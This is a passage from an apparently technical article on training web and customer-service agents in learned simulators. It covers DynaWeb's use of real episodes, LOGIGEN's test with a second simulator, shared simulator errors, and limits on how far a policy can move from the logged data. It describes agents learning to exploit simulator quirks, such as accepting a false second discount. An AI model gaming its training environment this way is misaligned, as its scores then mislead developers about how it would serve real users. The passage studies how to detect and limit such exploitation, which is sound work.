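This is strong evidence that training in a fixed simulator can work on a long task, but it doesn't show how much the penalty contributed. *Reinforcement Learning* attributes the result to a more powerful simulator and 2,500 hours of varied recordings. Hafner and colleagues also hid the task from the part of the network that predicts the future, so only actions could influence its predictions. A web simulator that reads the agent's instruction, as WebWorld does, lacks this protection and may learn to predict whatever the instruction asks for.

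Keeping the agent near the logged data doesn't help when that data is misleading. In the earlier example of customers who knew from emails when an item was in stock, "Buy" is a common action and always succeeds in the log. A penalty for unusual actions won't discourage it, and the models in an ensemble will all predict that it works.

### Mixing in real expert episodes

Ding and colleagues' DynaWeb starts with a web agent that has already learned from successful recordings, then trains it with reinforcement learning on simulated episodes of up to five steps. These episodes start from recorded pages at various stages of a task. DynaWeb randomly replaces half of them with real expert recordings from the agent's original training data. The agent's success rate rose from 15.8% to 31.0% on WebArena and from 28.9% to 38.7% on WebVoyager's live sites. On GitHub tasks, however, it fell from 14.1%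 to 11.2%. Fang and colleagues' simulator-trained agent had also got worse on that site.

Ding and colleagues then varied the share of real data. Agents trained only on simulated episodes tended to end up worse than they started. Those trained with about 40% real episodes improved a lot, and adding more real data helped progressively less. An untrained language model was a worse simulator, but the agent trained with it and the expert recordings still reached 20.9% on WebArena.

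It isn't clear why the real episodes help. The agent may benefit from their accurate pages, or from their successful actions, since rewarding those probably works much like imitation. Adding failed real episodes would help separate the two explanations, because they contain accurate pages but no actions worth copying.

Simulated episodes worked best at four to five steps. About 36% of the recorded steps in Ding and colleagues' test data loaded a substantially different page, and the simulator got about 12% of those completely wrong, or roughly 4% of all steps. If these errors were independent, about 80% of five-step episodes would avoid them, but only 41% of 20-step episodes would. The agent's own steps may be harder to predict than these recorded ones.

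### Testing in a second simulator

When real tests are impossible, a developer can run the agent in a simulator that wasn't used to train it. If the agent has learned to exploit a quirk of the training simulator, its score should fall in a simulator without that quirk.

In *LOGIGEN*, for example, training with a low-temperature simulated customer raised an agent's training rewards but hurt its benchmark results. DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer in training, and the tests used both DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4.1. The agent's scores stayed high with DeepSeek-V3.2, but with GPT-4.1 its score on retail tasks peaked after about 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply. The agent trained with the customer at a temperature of 1.0 eventually overtook it in the GPT-4.1 tests.

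Testing only with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer would have missed the decline. But *LOGIGEN*'s headline success rate of 79.5% comes from tests in which DeepSeek-V3.2 again played the customer. That agent was trained at the safer temperature of 1.0, but a score with a different customer model would be more convincing. The decline with GPT-4.1 shows that the low-temperature agent's skill depended on its training partner, but GPT-4.1 isn't a real customer either, so the test doesn't measure how well the agent would serve people.

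A good score in both simulators is weaker evidence than a bad score in one, because the two may share an error. Simulators trained on the same log have the same gaps, and those built on the same language model may fill them in the same way. Even different language models were trained on much of the same text about shops, where discount codes usually lower the price. Suppose 30% of simulators wrongly accept a second discount. A second simulator would miss an agent's use of this fault 30% of the time if errors were independent, but every time if both simulators learned the fault from the same source.

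Developers can partly check for shared errors by counting the held-out steps that both simulators get wrong. If each simulator is wrong on 5% of steps and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 0.25% of steps. If both are wrong on 3%, they share most of their mistakes. The best second simulator is one that makes its predictions in a different way, such as a short program that applies the shop's written pricing rules. If developers use the second simulator's scores to decide when to stop training, they need a third simulator for the final test.

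### How far to let the agent move

A tight limit keeps the agent where the log has enough data to evaluate it, but it also restricts useful actions that are rare in the log. Suppose the agent on the cart page may take an action at most *c* times as often as the logged visitors did. The next table is for an action that makes up 1% of the log, which could be either the false second discount or a member's coupon that really saves $5. The other actions keep their relative frequencies.

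| Limit *c* | Largest share of the rare action | Simulator accuracy if it is the false discount | Average saving per visit if it is the real coupon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 97.8% | $0.05 |
| 5 | 5% | 94.2% | $0.25 |
| 10 | 10% | 89.8% | $0.50 |
| 30 | 30% | 72.0% | $1.50 |

To guarantee 95% accuracy, the developer would have to set the limit at about 4. The coupon would then save at most 20 cents per visit on average, compared with $5 for an agent that always used it.

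A tight limit makes sense if experts produced the log, because the agent can do well by staying close to what they did. It makes less sense if the log is poor. When Kidambi and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot with MOReL, it scored 3,663 using a partly trained policy's log but only 1,001 using a random policy's. Looser limits can help when the simulator is accurate beyond the logged data. One of MOPO's tests used a log of a simulated cheetah running to train a policy for a new task, jumping while running. MOPO's policy scored 4,017 on the new task, compared with 1,809 for the best logged episode.

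The best use of even a few real trials is to test the actions that are rare in the logged data but that the agent would take most often under a looser limit. If twenty real attempts to use the coupon all succeeded, the developer could be 95% confident that it fails less than 14% of the time. One failed attempt at a second discount would be a good reason to keep the limit on that action.
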